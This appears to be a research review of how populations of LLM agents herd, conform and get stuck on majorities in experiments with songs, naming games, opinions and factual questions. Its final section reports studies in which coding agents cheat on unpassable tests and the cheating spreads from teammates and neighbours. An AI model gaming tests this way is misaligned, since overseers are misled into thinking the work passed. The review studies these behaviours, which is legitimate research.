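The researchers used the music generator Suno to create 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned the songs' reputations in training. Agents saw titles and lyrics but heard no music. Each agent's prompt gave it an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. The agent looked through all 48 titles, chose exactly four songs, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent took its turn.

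Each model supplied the agents for 17 separate worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. In the eight weak-influence worlds, each with 720 agents, the counts appeared beside titles listed in random order. The eight strong-influence worlds were the same size and also displayed the counts, but listed the most recommended songs first. Agents in the influence worlds saw the counts both when choosing what to read and when deciding what to recommend. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

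Five of the 13 were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other eight answered directly.

### How far the counts moved choices

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the songs' shares are, but not which songs gained. Hashemi and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another:

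D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in an influence world, and qᵢ is its share in the independent world. The formula averages the logarithm of pᵢ/qᵢ across songs, weighting each song by its share in the influence world. D is zero if every song has the same share in both worlds, and it is large when songs that agents rarely recommend in the independent world collect many recommendations in the influence world. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers first added half a recommendation to every song's count in both worlds.

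In the Amber and Blue example, 60% of agents choose Amber when they choose alone. If Amber ends with 90% of the choices, D is 0.23. If Blue ends with 90%, D is 0.55, although the Gini coefficient is the same in both cases.

Averaged over the 13 models, D was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. When the list was in order of popularity, OpenAI's GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, diverged more than eight times as much.

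The gap between agents and people was smaller under strong influence because people reacted more to the order of the list. Sorting the titles by popularity raised the agents' average divergence by about 65%, but judging by the two ratios, it more than tripled people's divergence. When the order was random, most models chose about equally often from every position, while people strongly favoured the top. People were probably responding partly to position and not just to the counts. Hashemi and colleagues therefore conclude that their strong-influence comparison is more likely to understate than overstate how much more the agents copied.

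Parallel worlds also ended up further apart with agents than with people. Under strong influence, in populations of non-reasoning models, a song's share differed between two worlds by an average of 2.9 percentage points, which is more than the average song's share. The difference was about 1.5 points for reasoning models, close to the 1.3 points for people. When agents chose alone, it was below 0.3 points. All 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence, but three reasoning models, GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

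Seeing the counts increased inequality between songs less among reasoning models than among people. The Gini coefficient rose by 0.13 under weak influence and 0.19 under strong influence for reasoning models, compared with 0.15 and 0.31 for people and 0.34 and 0.44 for non-reasoning models. But even before seeing any counts, both kinds of agents concentrated their choices on fewer songs than people did, by a wide margin, presumably because agents running on the same model tend to like the same songs. A lopsided market of agents is therefore weaker evidence of copying than an equally lopsided market of people.

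### The first 30 agents

To see how much early choices mattered, Hashemi and colleagues compared two predictors of a song's success. They correlated its share of recommendations among the first 30 agents in its world with its share among all later agents. They also correlated its share in the independent world with its share over the whole run. The table gives both correlations for people and for some of the models.

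| Population | First 30, weak influence | Independent appeal, weak influence | First 30, strong influence | Independent appeal, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.316 | 0.740 | 0.723 | 0.557 |
| GPT-5 | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.815 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.947 | 0.741 | 0.858 | 0.779 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.792 | 0.305 | 0.998 | 0.118 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.878 | 0.738 | 0.882 | 0.689 |
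| Non-reasoning models, average | 0.866 | 0.487 | 0.932 | 0.336 |

With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the last 690 agents in each world mostly reproduced the ranking set by the first 30. That early ranking had little to do with which songs the model's agents recommend when they choose alone. No other experiment on songs has come closer to a result determined purely by early luck.

For GPT-5, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices well (a correlation of 0.889), but so did independent appeal, so the early agents must largely have picked songs that the later ones would have liked anyway. A high correlation with early choices is evidence of luck only to the extent that it exceeds the correlation with appeal. Under strong influence, the difference between the two correlations averaged 0.60 for non-reasoning models and 0.19 for reasoning models.

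Early choices predicted success better than independent appeal did for every model under strong influence and for all but GPT-5 under weak influence. Among people, this was true only when the site ranked the songs. In the unranked experiment, independent appeal predicted success far better than the first 30 visitors' choices did.

Part of that contrast may come from noise in the human data. Thirty agents can make up to 120 recommendations, but the median Music Lab visitor downloaded nothing, so the record of the first 30 visitors is much noisier. Noise lowers a correlation, so the human figure of 0.316 is probably too low. But noise does not explain why appeal predicted success so much better for people than for the average non-reasoning model.

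### Little sign of correction

Hashemi and colleagues also repeated van de Rijt's split-half test for self-correction. People's later choices matched the independent ranking better than their earlier ones did in 15 of 16 worlds. Among agents, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, with no consistent direction across models. Under strong influence, the average change was close to zero.

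A change of zero can mean that a population is stuck far from its independent ranking, or that it was close all along and had little to correct. GPT-5's final shares correlated with independent appeal at 0.8 or more under both kinds of influence, so it had limited room to improve. Gemma 3 4B had plenty of room to improve but kept the ranking its first agents had set.

Agents corrected less than people over a run of similar length, but 720 agents are too few to distinguish permanent lock-in from very slow correction.

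### More capable models copied less

Models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, general problem-solving and work as an agent, diverged less from independent appeal. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence correlation was just short of statistical significance. Higher-scoring models also varied less between worlds, relative to how much they varied when their agents chose alone.

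This trend does not establish that capability reduces copying, because the models also differ in size and training, and the highest-scoring ones all reason before answering. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered directly, both outscored the same two reasoning models. Compared with the final shares of those two models, Claude Haiku 4.5's followed independent appeal more closely and DeepSeek-V3.1's followed it less closely.

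Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score of the 13 models, at 48. The strongest models available in late 2026 are considerably more capable than any in the experiment, and if the trend continues, they would herd less on a task like this one. Hashemi and colleagues expect this, but warn that agents doing harder work may face stronger pressures to conform, such as arguments from other agents or rewards for agreeing.

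### How fair the comparison with people is

Nobody has given people and agents the same version of the task. The agents read lyrics, while the people listened to songs. Each agent had to examine four songs, but people could choose how many to listen to. In the unranked experiment, people saw a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and say that only a matched experiment on people could rule out the design as the cause of the difference.

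The change from downloading to recommending may matter most. Someone downloading a song for themselves needs to know only whether they like it, but an agent deciding what to recommend to others has good reason to consider what others have recommended. Some of the extra copying could therefore come from a sensible reading of the instructions.

Each population ran on a single model, so the result may reflect the agents' similarity as much as their copying. A population that mixed several models might herd less even if each agent copied just as much, but Hashemi and colleagues did not test one.

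Some explanations for the effect look less likely. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes the models' output less random, did not reduce the effect on average. Letting agents read twelve songs instead of four weakened it but did not eliminate it. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the songs' popularity in every log, so at least that model was responding to the counts and not merely to a longer prompt.

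An agent might also recognise the Music Lab experiment and imitate its well-known result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review of 576 studies that simulate social behaviour with LLMs, reports that six recent models correctly inferred the purpose of a study from its instructions in 65% of cases. When the reviewers redesigned five such studies to remove this and other flaws, the original effects often disappeared or reversed.

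But recognition does not explain the pattern across models. In the reviewers' pilot study, older models recognised about 51% of experiments, so newer models seem to be better at recognising them. If agents herded because they knew what Music Lab had found, the more capable models should have herded more, but they herded less.

Knowing a result also does not make a model good at reproducing it. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, tested models on 30 effects from classic studies of people. The best model scored 0.847 when it predicted the direction of each effect, but 0.453 when simulated participants had to produce the effect by interacting. They argue that small differences between how models and people respond can build up over a chain of interactions. Agents could therefore know how people behave in a market for songs and still behave differently.

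### Giving unpopular questions a head start

An earlier experiment found more stable favourites. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Choice Behavior of Large Language Models*, built a question-and-answer site modelled on Quora and let agents choose which questions to open. The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o and two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. One set had 60 questions on 12 topics, and a second had 36 questions about science. Each run had 100 visits, and the researchers cleared the agent's memory between them, so the displayed numbers of views, likes and answers were the only trace of earlier visits.

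When the site hid these numbers, the models strongly preferred some subjects. All four favored technology and science, and most neglected history and the arts. When the site displayed the numbers, starting from zero, choices became more concentrated, but the same questions tended to lead. Questions' popularity with and without visible numbers had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.84. Copying mostly enlarged preferences the models already had, as in the row of the Amber and Blue table where Amber always wins by more.

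Both experiments tested GPT-4o. On the question site, its choices when it could see the counts correlated with its independent choices at 0.80 and 0.84, compared with 0.67 for songs. The two studies used different kinds of correlation, so the figures are only roughly comparable. A plausible reason for the difference is that an agent can tell what a question is about by reading it, while a song title like "Moonlight Laundry" gives it little information besides the count.

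Wu and colleagues then gave the nine least popular questions 50 views each and left the rest at zero. The models opened these nine much more often than before, and a few became very popular. Most of the original favourites stayed popular. The models therefore responded to both the false view counts and their own preferences, as people did when Salganik and Watts inverted the counts in Music Lab.

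People later corrected many of those false leads. It is unclear whether the models would have done the same, because totals over a whole run don't show whether the head start was fading by the end. The experiment also had only three runs per condition, too few to show how much the winners varied by chance.

### Individual models against a unanimous group

Experiments on single models give a different answer on whether AI agents copy more than people. In most of them, a researcher writes the other participants' answers into the prompt, whereas Asch's line-matching experiments used actors. The model's answers don't affect what anyone sees next, so these experiments measure copying without the feedback that turns it into a cascade.

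In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions with a single correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison task. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The paper compares this with 32% for people in a 1990 experiment. One small Llama model switched 41% of the time, but none of the others exceeded 17%. Asking the models to reason first cut the average in half.

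The models and the people also differed in how they responded to dissent. In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the correct answer greatly reduced conformity. Soffer and colleagues found that an ally made no difference to their models if the ally and the wrong majority had the same group label. That result may depend on the labels. In Hussain and Nielbo's *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (2026), which used no groups, one correct dissenter lowered conformity from 22.8% to 15.3% on a broad test of knowledge.

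Models conform less than people on factual questions but herd more than people on songs. A likely reason is that a model can check a factual answer against what it knows. In Hussain and Nielbo's study of 23 open models, more accurate models conformed less, while a model's size had no relation to conformity. The link with accuracy was even stronger across subjects, with models conforming less on subjects where they did better when answering alone (a correlation of −0.92).

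With songs, there is nothing of this kind to check. People can rely on their own tastes, but an agent whose prompt mentions a fondness for jazz has much less to go on, so a visible count may be the most informative thing it has. This is a conjecture, because no experiment has yet compared questions of taste with questions of fact in the same models.

### Whether models are easier to mislead than to correct

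*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) concluded that wrong answers spread more easily than right ones. Copying would do little harm if the reverse were true. Four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone, then again after seeing answers from six invented peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their initially correct answers when the peers disagreed with one another, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Peers who were all correct had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%.

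The comparison exaggerates the difference. In the group that disagreed, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the correct answer was already ahead. Moving from that split to unanimous support for the correct answer is a smaller change than moving to unanimous support for a wrong one. In the final figures alone, wrong peers overturned 63% of correct answers and correct peers fixed 51% of wrong ones, a much narrower gap. Qu and colleagues add that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons that might have helped it see its mistake.

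Hussain and Nielbo's larger study suggests the opposite. Their models had between 14 and 70 billion parameters and saw four peers all give the same answer. The table compares the two studies. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, GPQA contains difficult science questions, and SimpleQA asks for obscure facts without giving answer choices.

| Test | Correct answers lost when all peers are wrong | Wrong answers fixed when all peers are right |
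|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, average | 63% | 51% |
| The same study, Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 98% |
| The same study, Gemma 2 9B | 18% | 5% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU | 25% | 60% |
| The same study, GPQA | 59% | 70% |
| The same study, SimpleQA | 82% | 94% |

On all three of Hussain and Nielbo's tests, models were easier to correct than to mislead. Qwen2.5-7B almost always followed unanimous peers, while Gemma 2 9B rarely did. AI models are not generally easier to mislead than to correct. How easily a model is swayed depends largely on which model it is and whether it knew the answer or was guessing.

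When a model cannot answer a question, agreement among its peers seems to persuade it whether or not they are right. In Qu and colleagues' study, models that started with a wrong answer switched to a different wrong answer 57% of the time when their peers unanimously chose it, about as often as they accepted a correct answer from unanimous peers. Prompts that make models more resistant to wrong peers usually also make them less willing to learn from right ones.

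These rates give a rough idea of when a wrong consensus could last. Suppose agents running on a mixture of models answer an MMLU question that three quarters of them would get right alone, about average for Hussain and Nielbo's models. If every agent so far has been wrong, a quarter of the newcomers who would have been right alone give up their answer. About 56% of all newcomers still answer correctly, so the wrong majority shrinks. On GPQA, only 37% would be right alone and 59% of those give up their answer, so only 15% of newcomers answer correctly. A wrong consensus could easily survive there, as it did among people on Frey and van de Rijt's difficult questions.

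The calculation assumes that a long history of wrong answers is no more persuasive than four peers. It also would not work for a population running on one model, because its agents are likely to be right or wrong together.

### How copying grows with the size of the group

Some evidence suggests that models' influence curves jump near the halfway point, which would make lock-in more likely. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) describes experiments in which one agent made a decision after hearing from five others. The agent's accuracy fell as more of the five argued for a wrong answer, and with some models it fell more steeply once a majority did. Five peers are too few to trace the curve in detail.

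Extra peers beyond that point may add little. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six much newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a version of Google's Gemini 4. They asked each model to fill the blank in a sentence 100 times to measure how often it chose each word. They then asked it to choose between words, first alone and then after telling it that up to ten other participants had all picked the one it had chosen less often. Conformity grew as the number of participants rose from one to five and barely changed between five and ten.

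Whether the model found the other word plausible mattered far more. If the model had sometimes written that word itself, seeing ten participants choose it made the model 49 percentage points more likely to do the same. The increase was 30 points for a word it had never written but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. For words the models had sometimes written, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the largest increase, at 73 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 the smallest, at 33.

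Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compare the first case to treating other people's answers as information. They compare the second, in which a model adopts words it had never written, to conforming under social pressure, though they do not claim that models feel any. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports signs that models sometimes conform as if under social pressure, some much more than others.

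The results for newer models suggest that more capable models copy less mainly because they are less often uncertain. Even recent models readily follow the group when several answers are acceptable, as with songs or arbitrary names.

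## Why some experiments find chance winners and others a fixed one

In Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment, different songs became hits in different worlds, and early choices usually predicted the hits better than independent appeal did. In Flint and colleagues' simulations of large naming-game populations, the same word won every time. Both studies included GPT-4o, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference.

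The results are compatible if we separate which final outcomes are possible from which one a population reaches. The possible outcomes depend on how strongly agents follow a majority compared with how strongly they lean towards one option. If more than one outcome is possible, the population's starting state largely determines which one it reaches.

### Fifty agents who keep revising

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 agents, with each group running on a single model. Each agent began with one of two opposing opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions and chose which opinion to support. Agents exchanged no arguments and had no memory, even of their own previous opinion. The researchers tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.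 Most pairs were political or social, but six were everyday choices such as pizza or pasta.

Some groups were run from several starting points, 25 times each. One pair of competing opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". With Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups that began evenly divided always settled on self-identification. When 70% of agents began with biological sex classification, some groups settled on self-identification and others on biological sex classification. When 90% began with biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed with it.

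Groups running on the same model never got stuck when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels. Even those that began with a large majority for fossil fuels ended up supporting renewable energy. The outcome depends on the model as well as the topic, since groups running on Llama 3.1 8B always returned to gender self-identification.

De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups "misaligned", meaning only that each holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even start. A group that would normally settle on pizza but is stuck on pasta counts as misaligned.

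### The response curve

For almost every model and pair, one formula described how the agents responded:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

P(m) is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion. m, the group's current division, is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. β is the pull of the majority, and h is the bias towards the first opinion. tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that also runs from −1 to 1.

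If β is zero, agents choose at random. The bias h is on the same scale as m, and an agent is equally likely to pick either opinion when m = −h. With h = 0.2, for example, the second opinion needs support from 60% of the group to cancel the bias.

This is the logistic influence curve in different notation. If x is the first opinion's popularity, then m = 2x − 1, and the formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2βh) · e^(2β(1 − 2x)))

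The strength of influence, b, is therefore 2β, and the gap in appeal, d, is tanh(β|h|). In the Amber and Blue example with b = 4, β is 2 and the bias towards Amber is about 0.1.

The curve can be steep enough around the halfway point to have much the same effect as a jump. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) puts β at about 7 for GPT-4o. An unbiased agent with that β would pick an option 20% of the time when 45% of the group supported it, and 80% of the time when 55% did.

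### Which majorities can last

A group is in equilibrium when the agents' responses reproduce its current division, which requires

m = tanh(β(m + h))

Suppose the bias favours the first opinion but most of the group supports the second, so h is positive and m is negative. If the bias is weak, there is a stable equilibrium with a large majority for the second opinion and an unstable one with a smaller majority. If the majority shrinks below the unstable equilibrium, the group tends to switch to the first opinion. As the bias gets stronger, the two equilibria move closer together until they merge at a critical bias, h_c. Beyond h_c, neither exists.

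At the point where they merge, the curve tanh(β(m + h)) only touches the diagonal, so its slope there is 1. The slope of this curve is β(1 − tanh²(β(m + h))), which at an equilibrium equals β(1 − m²). Setting that to 1 gives m = −√(1 − 1/β). The equilibrium condition can also be rearranged as h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting the value of m into this gives

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

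A majority against the bias can last only if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than h_c. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27.

The table gives the critical bias for several values of β. The last column shows how often an agent with exactly that bias would pick its favoured opinion in an evenly divided group.

| Pull of the majority, β | Critical bias, h_c | Choices of the favoured opinion at an even split |
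|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

With β = 4, a group can stay stuck on an opinion that its members would reject 98% of the time if the group were evenly divided. So even if members strongly prefer an opinion in a neutral setting, the group may not return to it.

De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for each model and pair, and compared them with this boundary. Groups could get stuck on the opinion the model disfavoured in more than 60% of pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 30% with ChatGPT (the small model GPT-5 mini). To test this prediction, they took 20 random pairs for each model and ran ten groups per pair, with 95% of agents starting on the disfavoured opinion. The boundary correctly separated the pairs that stayed stuck from those that recovered.

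These percentages depend on the set-up. The researchers tried five wordings of the prompt, and the curve kept its shape, but β and h changed enough that a pair could get stuck under one wording and recover under another. They also turned the models' reasoning off or set it to a minimum. Reasoning models generally herded less in the song experiment, so the same models might get stuck less often with more reasoning.

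De Marzo and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to follow the majority more closely, whereas in the song experiment more capable models copied less. This is probably because the agents in De Marzo's groups had only a list of opinions to evaluate, and a model that reads the list more accurately can follow it more closely. In the song experiment, a model that reads lyrics well can also use them to judge the songs.

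### Populations with only one possible outcome

Outside the boundary, neither luck nor a head start has a lasting effect. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found such populations with three small models. Each agent on a square grid saw its four neighbours' answers and replied "yes" or "no". De Nobili fitted a similar curve and found that bias far outweighed the neighbours' influence in all three models.

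The neighbours had the most influence on Llama 3.1 8B at its least random setting. Even there, according to the fitted values, an agent would give its favoured answer about 94% of the time when all four neighbours gave the other one. In De Marzo and colleagues' notation, β is roughly 1.4 and h is 2. Since h_c is always below 1, a fully connected group with these values could not get stuck. The prompt asked only what state the agent would like to have, so this bias may reflect a preference for a word rather than an opinion.

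Conversations between two agents can also have a fixed outcome. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of agents discussed various topics, starting from every combination of opinions. Their opinions typically moved towards a point that depended on the topic and was often close to the opinion the model gave when nobody had assigned it one.

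If β is below 1, the majority's pull is too weak to create a winner, and without a bias the only equilibrium is an even split. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) reports on groups of 50 agents choosing between two options with no reason to prefer either. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus groups always reached full agreement, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku groups never did.

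For most models in that study, β fell as the group grew, until agreement became practically impossible. This happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the limit to perception, because models may represent large quantities in a compressed way and so fail to detect the majority in a long list. It cites the evidence on compression as motivation for this explanation, not as proof.

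The limit may not apply to newer models. In the 2026 study, De Marzo and colleagues varied the group size from 20 to 500 for three models. As groups grew, β stayed level or rose slightly, and the bias tended to shrink. A higher β and a weaker bias would each make a larger group somewhat more likely to get stuck once it had a majority against its bias.

### How the start selects the winner

Inside the boundary, either option can hold a lasting majority, so the outcome depends on the population's starting state. The experiments used three kinds of starting state.

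In the naming game, all agents start at the same time with empty memories, and neither word has a lead. In a large group, early luck averages out and the agents' shared bias determines which word wins.

De Marzo and colleagues instead started some groups with a large majority. Larger groups are no less susceptible to this, because a 90% majority is proportionally the same in a group of 1,000 agents as in a group of 50, and random variation is less likely to erode it in the larger group.

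In the song experiment, agents arrived one after another and the counts started at zero. The first agent saw no recommendations, and the next few saw only a handful. This is true in a world of 700 agents or 700,000. Adding agents at the end doesn't average out the early luck, because later agents respond to the lead it created.

The Amber and Blue example shows how much the start can matter. Agents pick Amber 60% of the time at an even split, and β is 2. The table gives the approximate chance that Blue, the less appealing option, takes over. Agents respond to a given majority in the same way in every row.

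| How the population starts | 10 agents | 50 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided, then everyone revises | 27% | 8% | less than one in a million |
| 90% Blue, then everyone revises | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One agent after another, with no earlier choices | nearly 40% | nearly 40% | nearly 40% |

A researcher who ran only the first design with 1,000 agents would conclude that bias alone decides the outcome, but after running only the last, that luck matters a great deal.

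This explanation is an inference from how the experiments were designed. Nobody has tested the same model and options with all three kinds of start. The song and naming-game experiments also differed in other ways, including what the agents saw and how many options they had. A direct test would be fairly easy because it would only require changing the start of an existing experiment.

The lack of any history matters more than the order of arrival, because Blue would have almost no chance if the display started at 50 choices each. But a sequence that starts from zero can still have a fixed winner if the bias is strong enough, as may have happened on Wu and colleagues' question-and-answer site.

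*Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns* uses the same S-shaped curve for agents who arrive one at a time and never revise. The condition for equilibrium is identical, so the boundary is too. The difference is how long the effect of an early choice lasts. Nakayama and Mori (2020), in *Universal function of the non-equilibrium phase transition of nonlinear Pólya urn*, measure this by comparing a late agent's choices when the first agent picked an option with its choices when the first agent did not. The gap between them shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer if there is a single stable equilibrium, but if there are two, some of it remains however many agents follow.

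In the Amber and Blue example, most of the first agent's influence remains. A late agent is about 90 percentage points more likely to choose Blue if the first agent did.

Human groups can fall on either side of the boundary. In *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015), people guessed in turn after receiving private evidence and seeing earlier answers. Their influence curve had two stable equilibria when the private evidence was right five times in nine, so an early mistake could last, but only one when the evidence was right eight times in nine.

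### Who interacts with whom

All of De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw the whole group, but in practice agents often deal with only a few others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues tested whether limiting who can meet changes which word wins in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026). They simulated the naming game with the same four models and eleven word pairs as Flint and colleagues, in populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In one version, any two agents could meet. In the others, each agent could meet only its neighbours in a network. One of these networks had a few highly connected hubs, another spread connections more evenly, and in the sparsest every agent had exactly four partners.

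For 42 combinations of model and word pair, populations reached agreement in every run on every network. In 40 of these, the same word won most runs on every network and at every population size. Sparse networks often slowed agreement, up to twelvefold, but rarely changed which word won.

Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with larger populations. When each agent had four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and every run with 100,000. "Tall" almost always beat "short" when any two agents could meet, but usually lost on the two sparsest networks.

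These reversals became more consistent in larger populations, whereas reversals caused by luck would have become rarer, so the network must have changed the direction of the collective bias. This probably happened because agents met the same partners repeatedly. Passaro and colleagues' theory predicts that if partners changed constantly, the four-partner network would behave the same as a fully connected population. With fixed partners, an agent's memory fills up with the habits of a few neighbours, which affects the model's response.

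Fixed partners can also make agreement possible. Llama populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on "young" or "old" when everyone could meet, but always did on the two sparsest networks. Reshuffling the partners before every interaction made agreement disappear again.

A network can also prevent an overall winner by keeping groups apart. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had agents debate whether a ship with all its parts replaced is still the same ship. Distinct opinions could survive when agents were connected mostly to others who shared their initial view, but opinions converged more easily when agents often met the other side. The two models tested behaved differently on comparable networks, so the network alone did not determine the result.

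### How long a stuck majority lasts

When agents keep revising their opinions, a late change counts as much as an early one, which is not the case in a growing sequence. A stuck group will therefore eventually escape if its agents sometimes go against the majority. It escapes when enough of them do so at about the same time to push the group past its unstable equilibrium, and the bias then moves it the rest of the way.

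In the Amber and Blue example, support for Blue would have to fall from about 96% to about 60%. Most small dips reverse, because agents who see 90% support for Blue nearly always choose it.

den Hollander and Jovanovski (2019), in *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph*, give the average waiting time for a model of magnets with the same equilibria. It grows exponentially with the number of members, n. With β = 2 and a bias of 0.1, the main factor is e^(0.158n). If a round is long enough for each agent to revise once on average, a group of ten would escape after about a hundred rounds, and a group of 50 after tens of thousands. Every further 50 agents would multiply the wait by more than 2,000.

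A group could also return from Amber to Blue by chance, but this would take far longer, since the corresponding factor is about e^(0.54n). Given unlimited time, a revising group would therefore spend nearly all of it on the option it favours. This makes no practical difference for a large group, because no experiment or deployment would last long enough for the first escape.

Some majorities collapse without any such luck because they were never stable. Passaro and colleagues started some populations with every agent agreeing on one word and remembering only successful matches. In 15 conditions, all with Llama, the population abandoned the word without outside pressure. The abandoned words were "her" and "short", and populations abandoned "short" on every network.

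Giving reasons may also let agents leave a majority that they could not leave if they saw only a list of opinions. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated 9,600 groups, typically of 32 agents with different personas, who discussed mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. Each message contained a position and one supporting reason. The share of groups in which a clear initial majority weakened or lost reached 11% to 12% with GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5-9B.

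On the mathematics problems, majorities switched from wrong to correct answers more often than the reverse. El and colleagues fitted a model that combines bias with social pressure, as De Marzo and colleagues' does, but also allows some agents to have more influence than others. They found that agents with the correct answer had the most influence. De Marzo and colleagues' curve gives every supporter equal weight, so it may overestimate how long a wrong majority would last when agents can argue for the correct answer. On the political statements, discussion often moved groups toward right-wing positions, which El and colleagues think may reflect biases in the underlying models.

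## Does the pattern hold for agents doing real work?

An agent choosing a song, a name or an opinion loses little by copying the majority. But agents doing real work have tests to pass, and their output often stays in shared files where other agents reuse it. A method can spread because it works, which makes the role of luck harder to isolate.

### Cheating that pays

Vaid gave coding agents a test that honest code could not pass. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 7% of those that worked alone. The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

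Part of this increase had nothing to do with teammates. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and no such message. Cheating also rose from 0% to 14% when agents saw six teammates submit honest code and fail. In another experiment, seeing a cheat that had worked was enough for most agents to cheat, even when it didn't come from a teammate. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when the same cheat came from a teammate.

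Vaid also varied how many accepted cheats agents could see. The table gives the percentage of agents who cheated, for three OpenAI models.

| Model | No accepted cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

This is a rough influence curve, and most of the rise comes with the first cheat. Whether cheating spreads through a team therefore depends on whether any agent cheats first. If GPT-4.1 agents decide independently, a team of four has a 69% chance of having no cheating in the first round, and a team of 16 has a 22% chance. But a team that stays honest in one round faces the same risk in the next, and a single accepted cheat is enough to get most of the team cheating. Luck would therefore affect when cheating takes over more than whether it does.

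Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. In this set-up, the reward and the model largely determine the outcome, as a strong bias does in a population with only one stable equilibrium.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted a cheater in each to see how far cheating would spread. Every agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, none of it marked as accepted. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

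These networks ran separately, but Vaid put a cheater in each one and included no rival method. The results are good evidence that cheating spreads by contact, but they can't show whether chance would have led each network to favour a different method.

### Which cheat spreads

Even if cheating spreads because agents gain from it, which cheat spreads could depend on who finds one first. It also depends on the cheat itself. In one of Vaid's comparisons, 48 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a cheat another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 did after seeing one the experimenters had written.

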